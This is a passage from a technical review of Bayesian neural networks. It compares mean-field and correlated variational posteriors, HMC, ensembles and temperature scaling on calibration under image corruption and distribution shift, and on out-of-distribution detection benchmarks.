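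The MAP baseline on CIFAR-10 also looks weak. A last-layer Laplace approximation uses a MAP estimate as its mean and should change few of that estimate's predicted labels. Yet in the same comparison it had an accuracy of 89.4%, seven points above the MAP estimate and also above VIKING, and its NLL of 0.406 equalled VIKING's. The Laplace approximation must have started from a better-trained network, so VIKING's lead over the MAP estimate is weak evidence that its variances help.

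IVON gave the KL term its standard weight, but VIKING multiplied it by $10^{-5}$ on the two smallest problems, $10^{-6}$ on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and $10^{-7}$ on Imagenette. If the likelihood is a sum over all training images, as in the paper's formula, VIKING's objective is far from the ELBO. VIKING also sets the prior variance equal to $\sigma_{\text{ker}}^2$ throughout training, so a large kernel variance adds no KL penalty of its own.

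One experiment comes closer to separating the effect of the variances from that of the means. Fadel and colleagues first trained a classifier on Fashion-MNIST in the ordinary way for 20 epochs. They then either tuned only the two variances, or tuned them briefly before training the means as well. Tuning only the variances gave a good classifier, and training the means improved it. But the initial training used a very low learning rate, so some of that improvement may come from training the weights for longer.

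### Unfamiliar images under VIKING

For both VIKING and IVON, the OOD detection score was the largest variance of any class probability across sampled networks. The table also includes a post-hoc method by Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2025), which keeps a trained network's weights as the means and adds noise only within the kernel. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

| Familiar and OOD images | MAP | IVON | VIKING | Post-hoc kernel noise |
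|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST; Fashion-MNIST | 0.928 | 0.948 | 0.972 | 0.899 |
| MNIST; KMNIST | 0.934 | 0.945 | 0.965 | 0.856 |
| MNIST; EMNIST | 0.890 | 0.918 | 0.913 | 0.893 |
| Fashion-MNIST; MNIST | 0.728 | 0.801 | 0.898 | 0.914 |
| Fashion-MNIST; KMNIST | 0.791 | 0.867 | 0.926 | 0.907 |
| Fashion-MNIST; EMNIST | 0.659 | 0.739 | 0.830 | 0.928 |

With Fashion-MNIST as the training set, VIKING's AUROC is 0.06 to 0.10 higher than IVON's, and IVON's is 0.07 to 0.08 higher than the MAP estimate's. The differences are much smaller on MNIST. The MAP results come from the earlier study by Miani and colleagues and use a different out-of-distribution score, so the model may not account for the whole difference between MAP and the other two methods.

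The post-hoc method comes closest to testing correlated variances alone. It raised the AUROC by 0.12 to 0.27 on Fashion-MNIST but mostly lowered it on MNIST. It also made predictions on familiar images much worse. On Fashion-MNIST, its NLL was 1.529, against 0.410 for the MAP estimate, and its mean confidence was 13 points below its accuracy. MaxWEnt's wide variances similarly improved detection but worsened predictions on familiar images.

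With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set for networks trained on CIFAR-10, five of the six methods compared had AUROCs between 0.778 and 0.805. The choice of posterior made little difference for most methods on this harder task.

### Nearly identical variances

Fadel and colleagues plotted the variances that IVON learned on CIFAR-10 and found them nearly identical across weights. They take this as a sign that the posterior approximation is inaccurate. If the variances are all the same, a single number could replace the millions of variances in a large mean-field posterior.

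The cause may be the starting curvature that remains in IVON's slow average. This run started with a curvature of 1, and about 4.4% of it would remain after roughly 312,500 steps at the recommended $\beta_2$. With a weight decay of 0.0002, a weight with no measured curvature would then have a standard deviation of 0.0213, and a weight with a measured curvature of 0.004 would have one of 0.0204. Without the remaining starting curvature, the standard deviations would be 0.316 and 0.069.

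But even a perfect optimiser can produce identical variances. The best mean-field posterior for the linear model with 1,024 weights has them because every weight contributes equally to the one direction the data determine. Training IVON for longer, or from a different initial curvature, would help to show which explanation applies to it.

Whatever the cause, identical variances limit what sampling can reveal about an unfamiliar image. If $g$ is the gradient of a logit with respect to the weights, the predictive variance is approximately $\sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2$ under identical variances. Under VIKING it is

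$$\sigma_{\text{ker}}^2\lVert Pg\rVert^2+\sigma_{\text{im}}^2\lVert (I-P)g\rVert^2 .$$

The first formula gives two images the same variance if their gradients are equally long. The second can give them different variances if one gradient lies mostly in the kernel, where the training data provide no information. Two variances applied to the right subspaces could therefore be more useful than millions of independent ones, though specifying those subspaces takes far more information than two numbers, because they depend on the gradients of all the training images. The results on Fashion-MNIST are consistent with this, but a controlled test would keep VIKING's means and compare its two variances with a single shared one.

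### Training on the expected loss alone

Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, keep the noise in training but remove the KL term. They start with $q$ equal to the prior and minimise the expected loss $\mathbb E_q[L(w)]$. Although this objective does not reward variance, training need not reduce it to zero. In an overparameterised model, many distributions achieve the same minimum as a single well-fitting weight setting, and gradient descent may converge to one that keeps some variance.

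Take linear regression with two weights and one training input, $x=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, whose target requires the weights to add up to 2. The prior has mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. Write the covariance as $SS^\top$, where $S$ is a full matrix. Half the expected squared error is

$$\tfrac12\left(\sqrt2-x^\top\mu\right)^2+\tfrac12\,x^\top SS^\top x ,$$

and a gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ changes $S$ to $(I-\alpha xx^\top)S$. The part of $S$ along the data shrinks by a factor of $1-\alpha$, while the part at right angles does not change at all. With $\alpha=0.1$, 50 steps reduce the standard deviation along the data from 1 to 0.005 and leave it at 1 in the other direction. The gradient has no component in directions that the training data do not touch, so the prior's uncertainty survives there.

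A mean-field posterior would lose the uncertainty about the difference between the weights. With independent standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the variance part of the loss is $(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/4$. Minimizing this term shrinks both standard deviations to 0.077 after 50 steps and eventually to zero. Independent weights cannot have a certain sum and an uncertain difference, so removing the KL term works here only with a posterior that can represent correlations.

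### The 2-Wasserstein result

Wenger and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression with more weights than training points. If gradient descent starts at the prior and reaches the minimum expected loss, it ends at the distribution closest to the prior among all those that achieve this minimum. The distance here is the 2-Wasserstein distance. Its square is the smallest average squared distance that the probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two Gaussians with the same principal directions,

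$$W_2^2=\lVert\mu-\mu_0\rVert^2+\sum_i(s_i-s_{0,i})^2 ,$$

where $s_i$ and $s_{0,i}$ are the standard deviations along those directions. In the example, gradient descent moves the mean from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ and one standard deviation from 1 to 0, so $W_2^2=2+1=3$. A point estimate at $(1,1)$ fits the training data equally well but has $W_2^2=4$. The mean $(2,0)$ with the same covariance as the solution has $W_2^2=5$.

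The KL divergence could not play this role because it becomes infinite when a variance reaches zero. Training on the ELBO therefore always leaves some variance at the training inputs. Without the KL term, this variance falls to zero even if the labels are noisy, which makes predictions on familiar inputs too certain.

In the linear model, the result is also the distribution of an ensemble whose members each start from a random draw from the prior and train separately. The theorem covers stochastic gradient descent and momentum, but only for covariances written as $SS^\top$ with a dense $S$. A full $S$ would be far too big for a large layer, so in practice $S$ has few columns, and the remaining variance can cover only a few directions.

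Wenger and colleagues prove a similar result for binary classification with an exponential loss, assuming that the classes are linearly separable and that the training points nearest the boundary meet a further condition. The variance at the training inputs again vanishes, but the means keep growing in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so they roughly double between 1,000 and 1,000,000 steps. The classifier becomes more and more confident, and a single misclassified test image is enough to make the test loss grow without limit. Wenger and colleagues therefore apply temperature scaling in their image experiments.

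### Results on clean and corrupted images

The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with a pretrained ResNet-34 for all but MNIST. Only the input and output layers had distributions over their weights, with low-rank covariances. Training used one weight sample per step and needed as little as 10% more memory than training a standard network, but it often needed a lower learning rate and slightly more passes through the data.

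On clean images, Implicit Bias VI was about as accurate as SWAG, and only a deep ensemble was more accurate than the rest. Temperature scaling, ensembles and Implicit Bias VI all had much better NLL than the standard network and were consistently the best calibrated. Weight-space variational inference, which trains with the KL term, sometimes had worse NLL than the standard network.

The corrupted versions of these datasets include 15 kinds of change, such as blur, pixelation and impulse noise, here at the highest severity. Ensembles consistently had the lowest error. Implicit Bias VI was also more accurate than most other methods, and it had better NLL and ECE than the ensembles on every corrupted dataset. Temperature scaling of a standard network also gave consistently good NLL and ECE.

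Because Implicit Bias VI also uses temperature scaling, its good calibration cannot be due entirely to the weight variances. The fairest baseline is a point estimate with temperature scaling, which was among the best on both clean and corrupted images. Any advantage over this baseline could come from the variances or from the means, which training with noise also changes. The comparison cannot separate these effects because it includes no predictions made with the means alone.

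The weight-space baseline's poor results should not count against mean-field inference. Wenger and colleagues describe the Gaussian layers in their experiments as having "factorized covariances", but they mean covariances of the form $SS^\top$, which allow correlations that a mean-field posterior excludes.

### Correlated weights in the last layers

Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, compare point estimates, Bayes by Backprop and a posterior with correlated weights. They trained small classifiers on the same 640 features from a large, frozen image network. Their method, CF-VI, computes the exact distribution of a layer's output from its Fourier transform instead of sampling. It has one Bayesian layer of 64 units, with a full covariance over each unit's incoming weights. These covariances take about 13 million numbers for 40,960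 weights.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Point estimate | 81.7% | 0.782 | 0.056 |
| | Bayes by Backprop | 81.2% | 0.809 | 0.048 |
| | CF-VI | 81.3% | 0.790 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | Point estimate | 96.2% | 0.169 | 0.025 |
| | Bayes by Backprop | 96.1% | 0.160 | 0.019 |
| | CF-VI | 96.1% | 0.173 | 0.025 |

Bayes by Backprop slightly improves ECE on both datasets, but on CIFAR-100 its NLL is worse than the point estimate's. CF-VI's correlated posterior has a clearly lower ECE on CIFAR-100 but no advantage on CIFAR-10. CF-VI also differs in its training objective and avoids sampling noise, so the correlations may not explain its better result on CIFAR-100.

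Another way to introduce correlations is to write each weight matrix as a product $W=AB^\top$ of two narrow matrices and give the entries of $A$ and $B$ independent Gaussians. Entries in the same row or column of $W$ are then generally correlated. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) compared this approach with point estimates and mean-field posteriors on text, hospital records and air-quality forecasts.

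On film reviews, mean-field training lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 75.2% and raised NLL from 0.490 to 0.552. The low-rank posterior recovered most of the accuracy, at 80.6%, but its NLL was 0.527. For deaths in intensive care, NLL was 0.284 for the point estimate, 0.401 for mean-field and 0.433 for low-rank. Adding correlations to the posterior therefore did not reliably undo the increase in NLL seen with mean-field training.

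Low-rank posteriors helped OOD detection most in the air-quality task, which trained on one Chinese city and used another as the OOD set. The AUROC rose from 0.492 with independent weights to 0.710 with the low-rank posterior. On the other two tasks, the gains of 0.018 and 0.032 were within the variation between runs. The advantage may partly come from the low-rank networks having far fewer parameters (1.5 million instead of 19.8 million on the film reviews), which restricts the means and shrinks the KL term.

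### Can depth replace correlations?

In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue that assuming independent weights is less limiting in deep networks. They prove that a deep network with independent weights can produce distributions over functions similar to those of a shallower network with correlated weights. They therefore suggest adding layers instead of modelling the correlations directly.

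A linear network with two hidden units can produce correlated covariance from independent weights. Suppose the units have fixed incoming weight vectors $a_1=(1,1)$ and $a_2=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Their outgoing weights are $b_1$, with mean 1 and variance $1/42$, and $b_2$, with mean 0 and variance 1. The network's overall weight vector is $b_1a_1+b_2a_2$. All six weights are independent, but this vector has mean $(1,1)$, variance $1/21$ along $(1,1)$ and variance 1 at right angles to it. A single mean-field layer could not represent this correlated covariance.

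Maximising the ELBO is unlikely to find this solution. The second unit adds uncertainty where there are no data, so it does not improve the fit, and holding its incoming weights near $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ adds to the KL term. Training would therefore tend to switch the unit off, as in Trippe and Turner's over-pruned networks. Depth makes good mean-field posteriors possible, but Foong and colleagues found that maximising the ELBO removed well-placed uncertainty from deeper networks that started with it.

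## Corrupted and shifted images: does calibration survive?

Most of the calibration results so far come from test images that resemble the training images. In use, a lens may lose focus or a hospital may buy a new scanner, which changes the images but not the classes. Accuracy then usually falls, and a classifier stays calibrated only if its confidence falls by the same amount. Temperature scaling cannot ensure this, because the temperature is fitted on unshifted images. A mean-field posterior could do better if the shift moves images in directions where the weights are uncertain, since the predictive variance would then grow with the shift.

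### The 2019 benchmark

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues ran a large test of calibration on corrupted and shifted images. They rotated and moved MNIST digits by increasing amounts, and applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images at five intensities. Their mean-field networks used Flipout, the lower-noise version of Bayes by Backprop.

On MNIST, the mean-field network had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but by far the best Brier score on heavily shifted ones. It was the least confident method overall, and its most confident predictions were more accurate than those of any other method.

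On CIFAR-10 its advantage was smaller. The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile over all the corrupted test sets. (The Brier scores must be undivided, because division by ten classes would cap them at 0.2.)

| Method, CIFAR-10 | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.243 / 0.425 / 0.747 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.227 / 0.392 / 0.670 |
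| Mean-field | 0.029 / 0.064 / 0.187 | 0.250 / 0.363 / 0.604 |
| Mean-field, last layer only | 0.058 / 0.135 / 0.275 | 0.246 / 0.431 / 0.732 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.215 / 0.349 / 0.633 |
| Deep ensemble (10 networks) | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.165 / 0.299 / 0.572 |

The mean-field network has half the plain network's median ECE, but temperature scaling does slightly better at all three quartiles, so a rescaled point estimate is about as well calibrated as the mean-field posterior even on corrupted images. The mean-field network has a better Brier score than temperature scaling at the median and upper quartile, probably because it is more accurate or better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The ensemble has the best Brier scores throughout and by far the lowest ECE under heavy corruption. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no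 improvement at medium or high intensities, so the ensemble's size does not explain its advantage.

The mean-field network differed from the plain one in more than its weight variances. To make training work, Ovadia and colleagues gave variances to only one layer in each residual block, removed batch normalisation, changed the activation function, learned the width of the prior and searched for good starting values. Any of these changes could have affected how the network handled corrupted images.

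On ImageNet they could only use a mean-field last layer, which did not help. Its median ECE was 0.106, against 0.102 for the plain network, and its median NLL was 3.50, against 2.91. Full mean-field training also failed on a large advertising dataset. Researchers have since used IVON to train a full mean-field ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with good calibration on ordinary test images.

### A near-exact posterior does worse

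If an approximate posterior helps on corrupted images, a more exact one should help more. Izmailov and colleagues tested this with their HMC networks, trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. The HMC run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data. For the mean-field network, they started the means at weights trained with SGD, continued training for 300 passes and averaged 50 samples. Agreement in the table is the share of images that a method labels the same way as HMC. HMC's own figure is the agreement between one run of the sampler and the other two.

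| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, clean | Agreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| SGD | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% | 72.0% |
| Mean-field | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Deep ensemble (50 networks) | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 79.3% |

HMC is the most accurate on clean images, but its accuracy falls by 18.7 percentage points on corrupted ones, compared with 11 to 12 for the other three. The mean-field network is more accurate than SGD by 3.0 points on clean images and 4.4 on corrupted ones. Some of that gain may come from the extra training of the means, which the comparison can't rule out because it includes no mean-only prediction.

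On clean images, SGD was very overconfident, while the mean-field network and the ensemble were the best calibrated. Izmailov and colleagues do not report the mean-field network's ECE on corrupted images, so their evidence that it is robust to corruption comes from accuracy and likelihood.

They suggest that good results on corrupted images may be a sign of a poor posterior approximation. A test on MNIST digits with strong added noise supports this. A network trained by SGD was right almost 60% of the time, compared with only about 20% for a single HMC sample. Averaging many such samples could not make up the difference, but cooling the posterior to a temperature of 0.001 did.

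### Weights that had no effect in training

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explain why HMC fails. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, with a value of zero, so the first-layer weights that multiply them in a fully connected network have no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the exact posterior of such a weight is the same as its prior. The MAP estimate sets the weight to zero, where a Gaussian prior is highest.

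The difference matters once noise makes the corner pixels non-zero. Suppose 100 pixels were always black in training, their weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.2, and test noise gives each of them a value with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a posterior sample, the input to each hidden unit then changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100\times0.2^2\times0.5^2}=1$, whereas in the MAP network it does not change.

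This noise would average out in a linear model and leave the mean prediction unchanged, but it doesn't average out in a ReLU network. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is zero, but its average output is about 0.40 when its input is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1.

A point estimate is protected only if training runs long enough for its L2 penalty to shrink the unused weights. Izmailov and colleagues point out that without a penalty, these weights keep their random starting values.

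The argument also covers linearly related inputs. If every training image satisfies $\sum_j c_j x_j=c_0$, the combination $\sum_j c_j w_j-c_0 b$ of a unit's weights and its bias $b$ keeps its prior distribution. For two pixels that are always equal, this combination is the difference between their weights. In a convolutional network, each filter passes over the whole image, so no weight is tied to one dead pixel. The argument then depends on whether the pixels within each small patch are linearly related.

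To test the explanation, Izmailov and colleagues added noise to MNIST images in selected directions. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least hardly affected the MAP network but greatly reduced HMC's accuracy. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs, a ResNet-20 was also much less accurate with HMC (44%) than with a MAP estimate (69%).

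They also tried a prior that is narrow in the directions where the training data barely vary. It gives the first-layer weights the covariance $\alpha C+\epsilon I$, where $C$ is the covariance of the inputs and $\epsilon$ is small. With this prior, HMC became much more robust to most corruptions, although it still did worse than the MAP estimate on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

### Does a mean-field posterior have the same problem?

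Izmailov and colleagues list mean-field inference among the methods that do well under shift, but its independence assumption alone does not protect it from dead pixels. If a weight never affects the likelihood, maximising the ELBO leaves it at its prior distribution, so the best mean-field posterior would have the same noisy weights as the exact one.

The effect is different for correlated pixels than for constant ones. In the earlier regression example with two weights, the two features were always equal in training, and the mean-field posterior had far too little variance for inputs where they differ. This underestimated variance makes unfamiliar inputs hard to detect, but it would also protect the network from noise. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar but seldom constant, so the correlated case is probably more relevant to CIFAR-10.

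Dead pixels, which were always black in training, may even have helped the mean-field networks in the 2019 MNIST test. Moving a digit puts ink on some of these pixels. Ovadia and colleagues saw similar trends in a fully connected network, where the weights on those pixels could have kept large variances. The resulting noise would lower confidence as well as accuracy, and a network that makes more mistakes must be less confident to stay calibrated.

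### Signed calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) measured whether networks became overconfident or underconfident in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*. Their signed calibration error is the ECE without the absolute values. This reduces to accuracy minus mean confidence, so a negative value means overconfidence. Errors of opposite sign in different bins can cancel, but in these experiments the signed error was nearly always close to the ECE in size.

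The table compares several methods for training ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, all without batch normalisation. Each cell gives the result on clean images first, then at the highest corruption level. iVON is an earlier version of the IVON optimiser. Rank-1 VI multiplies a point estimate of each weight matrix by random factors for its rows and columns, so its weights are correlated.

| Method | Accuracy | Signed error | NLL |
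|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 92.5% / 68.9% | −0.045 / −0.217 | 0.296 / 1.494 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 92.4% / 69.0% | −0.040 / −0.203 | 0.282 / 1.430 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 89.8% / 58.4% | −0.046 / −0.268 | 0.387 / 2.413 |
| iVON | 84.2% / 61.7% | +0.024 / −0.086 | 0.464 / 1.201 |
| Rank-1 VI | 88.1% / 67.3% | +0.041 / −0.024 | 0.363 / 1.010 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% / 73.3% | +0.003 / −0.075 | 0.174 / 0.937 |
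| HMC | 90.3% / 59.2% | +0.068 / −0.054 | 0.320 / 1.225 |

Every method moves towards overconfidence as the images get worse. iVON, Rank-1 VI and HMC start out underconfident, so their calibration error is closer to zero at the highest corruption level. A method can therefore be well calibrated on corrupted images but poorly calibrated on clean ones. On the worst images, HMC is much better calibrated than the MAP estimate, even though it is almost ten points less accurate.

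Bayes by Backprop and iVON both use independent Gaussian weights, but under corruption Bayes by Backprop is more overconfident than the MAP estimate, while iVON is much less overconfident. Bayes by Backprop's mean confidence fell from 94.4% to 85.2%, a larger drop than the MAP estimate's fall from 97.0% to 90.6%. But its accuracy fell by 31 points, compared with 24 for the MAP estimate. It is more overconfident because its accuracy fell further, not because it failed to lower its confidence.

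Adding variances alone to the last layer of the MAP estimate, with a Laplace approximation, reduced overconfidence on the worst images only slightly, from 0.217 to 0.203.

### Cameras, satellites and microscopes

Artificial corruption may not resemble the shifts that occur in practice, so Seligmann and colleagues also used WILDS, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts. One task is to recognise 182 animal species in photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations. Another is to classify buildings and land use in satellite images from later years. A third is to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell received, using images from new laboratory batches. The networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and the researchers applied the three variational methods only to the last layer.

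Each cell gives accuracy, signed error and NLL on shifted images. The satellite results are for the region of the world where each method was least accurate.

| Method | Wildlife cameras | Satellite images | Cell images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 70.8% / −0.140 / 1.51 | 31.0% / −0.526 / 5.44 | 8.3% / −0.262 / 7.20 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 71.8% / −0.093 / 1.54 | 30.6% / −0.448 / 6.67 | 3.8% / −0.045 / 6.84 |
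| iVON | 72.5% / −0.084 / 1.33 | 30.0% / −0.514 / 4.56 | 0.3% / −0.009 / 7.21 |
| Rank-1 VI | 75.0% / −0.076 / 1.20 | 29.6% / −0.497 / 4.65 | 4.3% / −0.078 / 7.58 |
| Deep ensemble | 75.2% / −0.015 / 1.07 | 34.2% / −0.271 / 3.45 | 12.2% / −0.061 / 5.68 |

On the wildlife and satellite images, both mean-field methods are less overconfident than the MAP estimate at about the same accuracy, though iVON's advantage on satellite images is within the margin of error. Part of the gap on wildlife images existed before the shift, on images from familiar cameras, where the signed error was −0.104 for the MAP estimate, −0.075 for Bayes by Backprop and −0.076 for iVON.

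Bayes by Backprop has a clearly worse NLL than the MAP estimate on satellite images, despite being less overconfident on average. It must have given the correct class an extremely low probability on some images, which a signed average can hide.

The good calibration on cell images is of little use because iVON classifies only 0.3% of them correctly. Its NLL is 7.21, which is worse than the 7.04 it would get by giving every class equal probability. Changing the prior and weakening the KL term did not make Bayes by Backprop competitive on this task.

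Seligmann and colleagues used variances throughout the network for one more WILDS task, predicting household wealth from satellite images of African countries. Calibration here means how often the true value falls inside the predicted intervals. On unfamiliar countries, both Bayes by Backprop and the MAP estimate were badly overconfident, with signed calibration errors of −0.333 and −0.382. iVON diverged or fitted poorly at every setting they tried.

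### Why the studies disagree about overconfidence

Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) take a more negative view in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*. Drawing on earlier evaluations, they state that variational networks often become overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, and they attribute this overconfidence to posteriors that are too narrow.

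The claim fits the evidence in absolute terms, since both mean-field methods were overconfident at the highest CIFAR-10 corruption level and on every WILDS image task. But the MAP estimate was more overconfident in most of these comparisons, and so was the plain network of Ovadia and colleagues. Narrow posteriors can explain why a mean-field network is more confident than an exact posterior would be, but not why it would be more overconfident than a point estimate, which has no variance. When that happens, as with Bayes by Backprop on corrupted CIFAR-10, the means must also differ from the point estimate. Scoring the same network with its means alone would show how much of the overconfidence comes from them.

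The strength of the point estimate probably accounts for some of the disagreement, since weight noise helps a network more when it overfits. Izmailov and colleagues trained on fewer images and without augmentation, and their SGD network reached only 83.4% accuracy on clean images. Mean-field training improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. Seligmann and colleagues had a stronger baseline, a MAP estimate with 92.5% accuracy on clean images, and Bayes by Backprop was less accurate than this baseline on both clean and corrupted images.

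Training also matters. Izmailov and colleagues started from trained weights and Ovadia and colleagues searched carefully for good initial values, whereas Seligmann and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with mostly standard settings. A colder posterior is unlikely to be the main reason for Bayes by Backprop's poor result. Bayes by Backprop multiplied the KL term by 0.2, which is like counting each image five times, but iVON counted each one ten times and was much less overconfident.

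The 2019 results may have unfairly favoured mean-field inference, because Ovadia and colleagues removed batch normalisation only from their mean-field CIFAR-10 network. Seligmann and colleagues found that batch normalisation can cause much of the loss of performance under shift. On a WILDS dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals, the accuracy gap between familiar and shifted slides disappeared when they replaced the averages stored during training with averages from each batch of test images.

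For medical images, Xu and colleagues propose changing the training objective as well as the final probabilities. They add a loss term that penalises confident errors and uncertain correct answers, then use two temperatures to adjust different ranges of confidence and uncertainty. They report better calibration on chest X-rays, eye scans and skin lesions. Their tests focus on scarce data, rare classes and near-OOD inputs, so they provide less evidence about calibration when a known disease is imaged with a different scanner.

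## Unseen classes: a 2026 benchmark of OOD detection

Most earlier results on images from unseen classes come from papers that introduced a new method and compared it with existing ones. For their *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues instead ran more than 20 methods, including a mean-field posterior and an ordinary network, under one protocol. The mean-field network was usually worse than the ordinary one at OOD detection, and at best matched it.

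### The protocol

For CIFAR-10, Hofman and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for 200 passes through the data. For ImageNet, they started with a ResNet-50's published weights and trained it for 20 more passes. They repeated everything three times. The mean-field versions have an independent Gaussian for every weight in the convolutional and fully connected layers, and average over 100 samples.

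| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Prior mean | 0 | The pretrained weight |
| Prior standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Initial posterior standard deviation | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Near-OOD images | CIFAR-100 | SSB-hard, NINCO |
| Far-OOD images | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | Textures, iNaturalist |

SSB-hard contains 49,000 photographs from classes that are easy to confuse with the 1,000 training classes. NINCO is smaller, with 5,879 images, but its makers inspected every one to make sure it shows no object from a training class. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a near-OOD benchmark that mistakenly included a trained class among its OOD images. Correcting this mistake raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

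For OOD detection, the benchmark ranks images by epistemic uncertainty, measured as mutual information for a mean-field posterior or a deep ensemble. It also tests selective prediction, in which a classifier may decline to classify the images it is least certain about. For this test, the benchmark ranks images by total uncertainty, measured as predictive entropy, and reports the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over all rejection rates. A score of 0.982 therefore means an average error of 1.8%.

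### Results

The last two rows of the table use a credal set, which is a set of plausible predictions, instead of a single average. For the deep ensemble, the set contains every prediction whose probability for each class lies between the lowest and highest probabilities from the ensemble's members. For the ten mean-field networks, each trained with a different prior variance, the set contains all weighted averages of their ten predictions. The usual epistemic score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among the predictions in the set.

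| Method | CIFAR-10 near / far AUROC | CIFAR-10 selective | ImageNet near / far AUROC | ImageNet selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.872 / 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.777 / 0.779 | 0.927 |
| Mean-field | 0.828 / 0.835 | 0.982 | 0.748 / 0.778 | 0.930 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.874 / 0.919 | 0.994 | 0.788 / 0.803 | 0.914 |
| Deep ensemble (10 networks) | 0.901 / 0.928 | 0.997 | 0.783 / 0.820 | 0.935 |
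| Same ensemble, credal set | 0.918 / 0.952 | 0.997 | 0.800 / 0.828 | 0.930 |
| Ten mean-field networks, credal set | 0.872 / 0.898 | 0.988 | 0.800 / 0.823 | 0.934 |

On CIFAR-10, the mean-field network does clearly worse than the ordinary network. It trails by 0.077 on far-OOD detection, about five times the standard deviation between runs, and its average error in selective prediction is 1.8%, against 0.7%. On ImageNet, it does worse on near-OOD images, about as well on far-OOD images and slightly better in selective prediction.

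On ImageNet, temperature scaling raises the far-OOD AUROC by 0.024 and lowers the selective score by 0.013, even though it leaves the weights and predicted labels unchanged. With 1,000 classes, the small probabilities contribute a lot to the entropy, so rescaling the logits can change the entropy ranking of many images. The mean-field network's near-OOD deficit of 0.029 is not much larger than the 0.024 gain from temperature scaling.

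The deep ensemble and its credal version share the same ten trained networks, so the difference between those two rows comes from the score and the credal set. The difference is 0.017 on near-OOD images in both datasets. To see how the scores can differ, suppose nine networks give one of two classes a probability of 0.99 and the tenth gives it 0.01. The mutual information is about 0.29, because one outlying network has little influence on an average. The entropy gap is 0.64, the same as if the networks had split five against five.

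Together, the ten mean-field networks beat the single mean-field network everywhere, by 0.044 to 0.063 in AUROC, but they also use ten training runs, ten priors and a different score. Ten ordinary networks with a credal set do just as well on ImageNet and much better on CIFAR-10. These results give no sign that the variances inside each network helped.

### The uncertainty score

Mutual information is always zero for a single network, so the benchmark must have used a different score for the ordinary network. That score was probably the entropy of the network's class probabilities, which the benchmark also uses as a fallback for a different single-network method in selective prediction. The comparison between the two networks therefore changes both the model and the score.

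Hofman and colleagues tested how much the score matters by splitting the total uncertainty of each sampling method with two alternatives to entropy. The Brier version uses one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. Its epistemic part is the average squared distance between the sampled predictions and their mean. The zero-one version uses one minus the highest class probability. The table gives the AUROC of the same mean-field networks under all three scores.

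| Training set; OOD images | Mutual information | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100 | 0.828 | 0.812 | 0.682 |
| CIFAR-10; SVHN | 0.836 | 0.840 | 0.714 |
| ImageNet; SSB-hard | 0.692 | 0.669 | 0.577 |
| ImageNet; NINCO | 0.803 | 0.754 | 0.649 |
| ImageNet; iNaturalist | 0.781 | 0.749 | 0.632 |

The zero-one score does badly because its epistemic part is zero whenever all the samples give the same top class, as they do for most images, familiar or not. Changing the score can therefore lower detection performance by about 0.15, twice the largest gap between the mean-field and ordinary networks. The choice of score hardly mattered in selective prediction.

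None of these scores is the predictive entropy, which would have allowed a like-for-like comparison with the ordinary network and might well have improved detection. Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, notes that mutual information has done worse than predictive entropy at OOD detection in earlier work, despite the theoretical case for it. Mutual information is low when all the sampled networks give the same uncertain prediction. A low score is appropriate for an ambiguous digit, but CIFAR-10 has few ambiguous photographs, so an uncertain prediction shared by all the networks is often a useful sign that an image is unfamiliar.

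Raina proposes measuring disagreement on the logits instead. Let $z_m$ be the logit that sample $m$ gives to the predicted class, with negative values replaced by a tiny positive number. The score is

$$D=\frac{1}{\sum_m \eta_m^2},\qquad \eta_m=\frac{z_m}{\sum_{l} z_l}.$$

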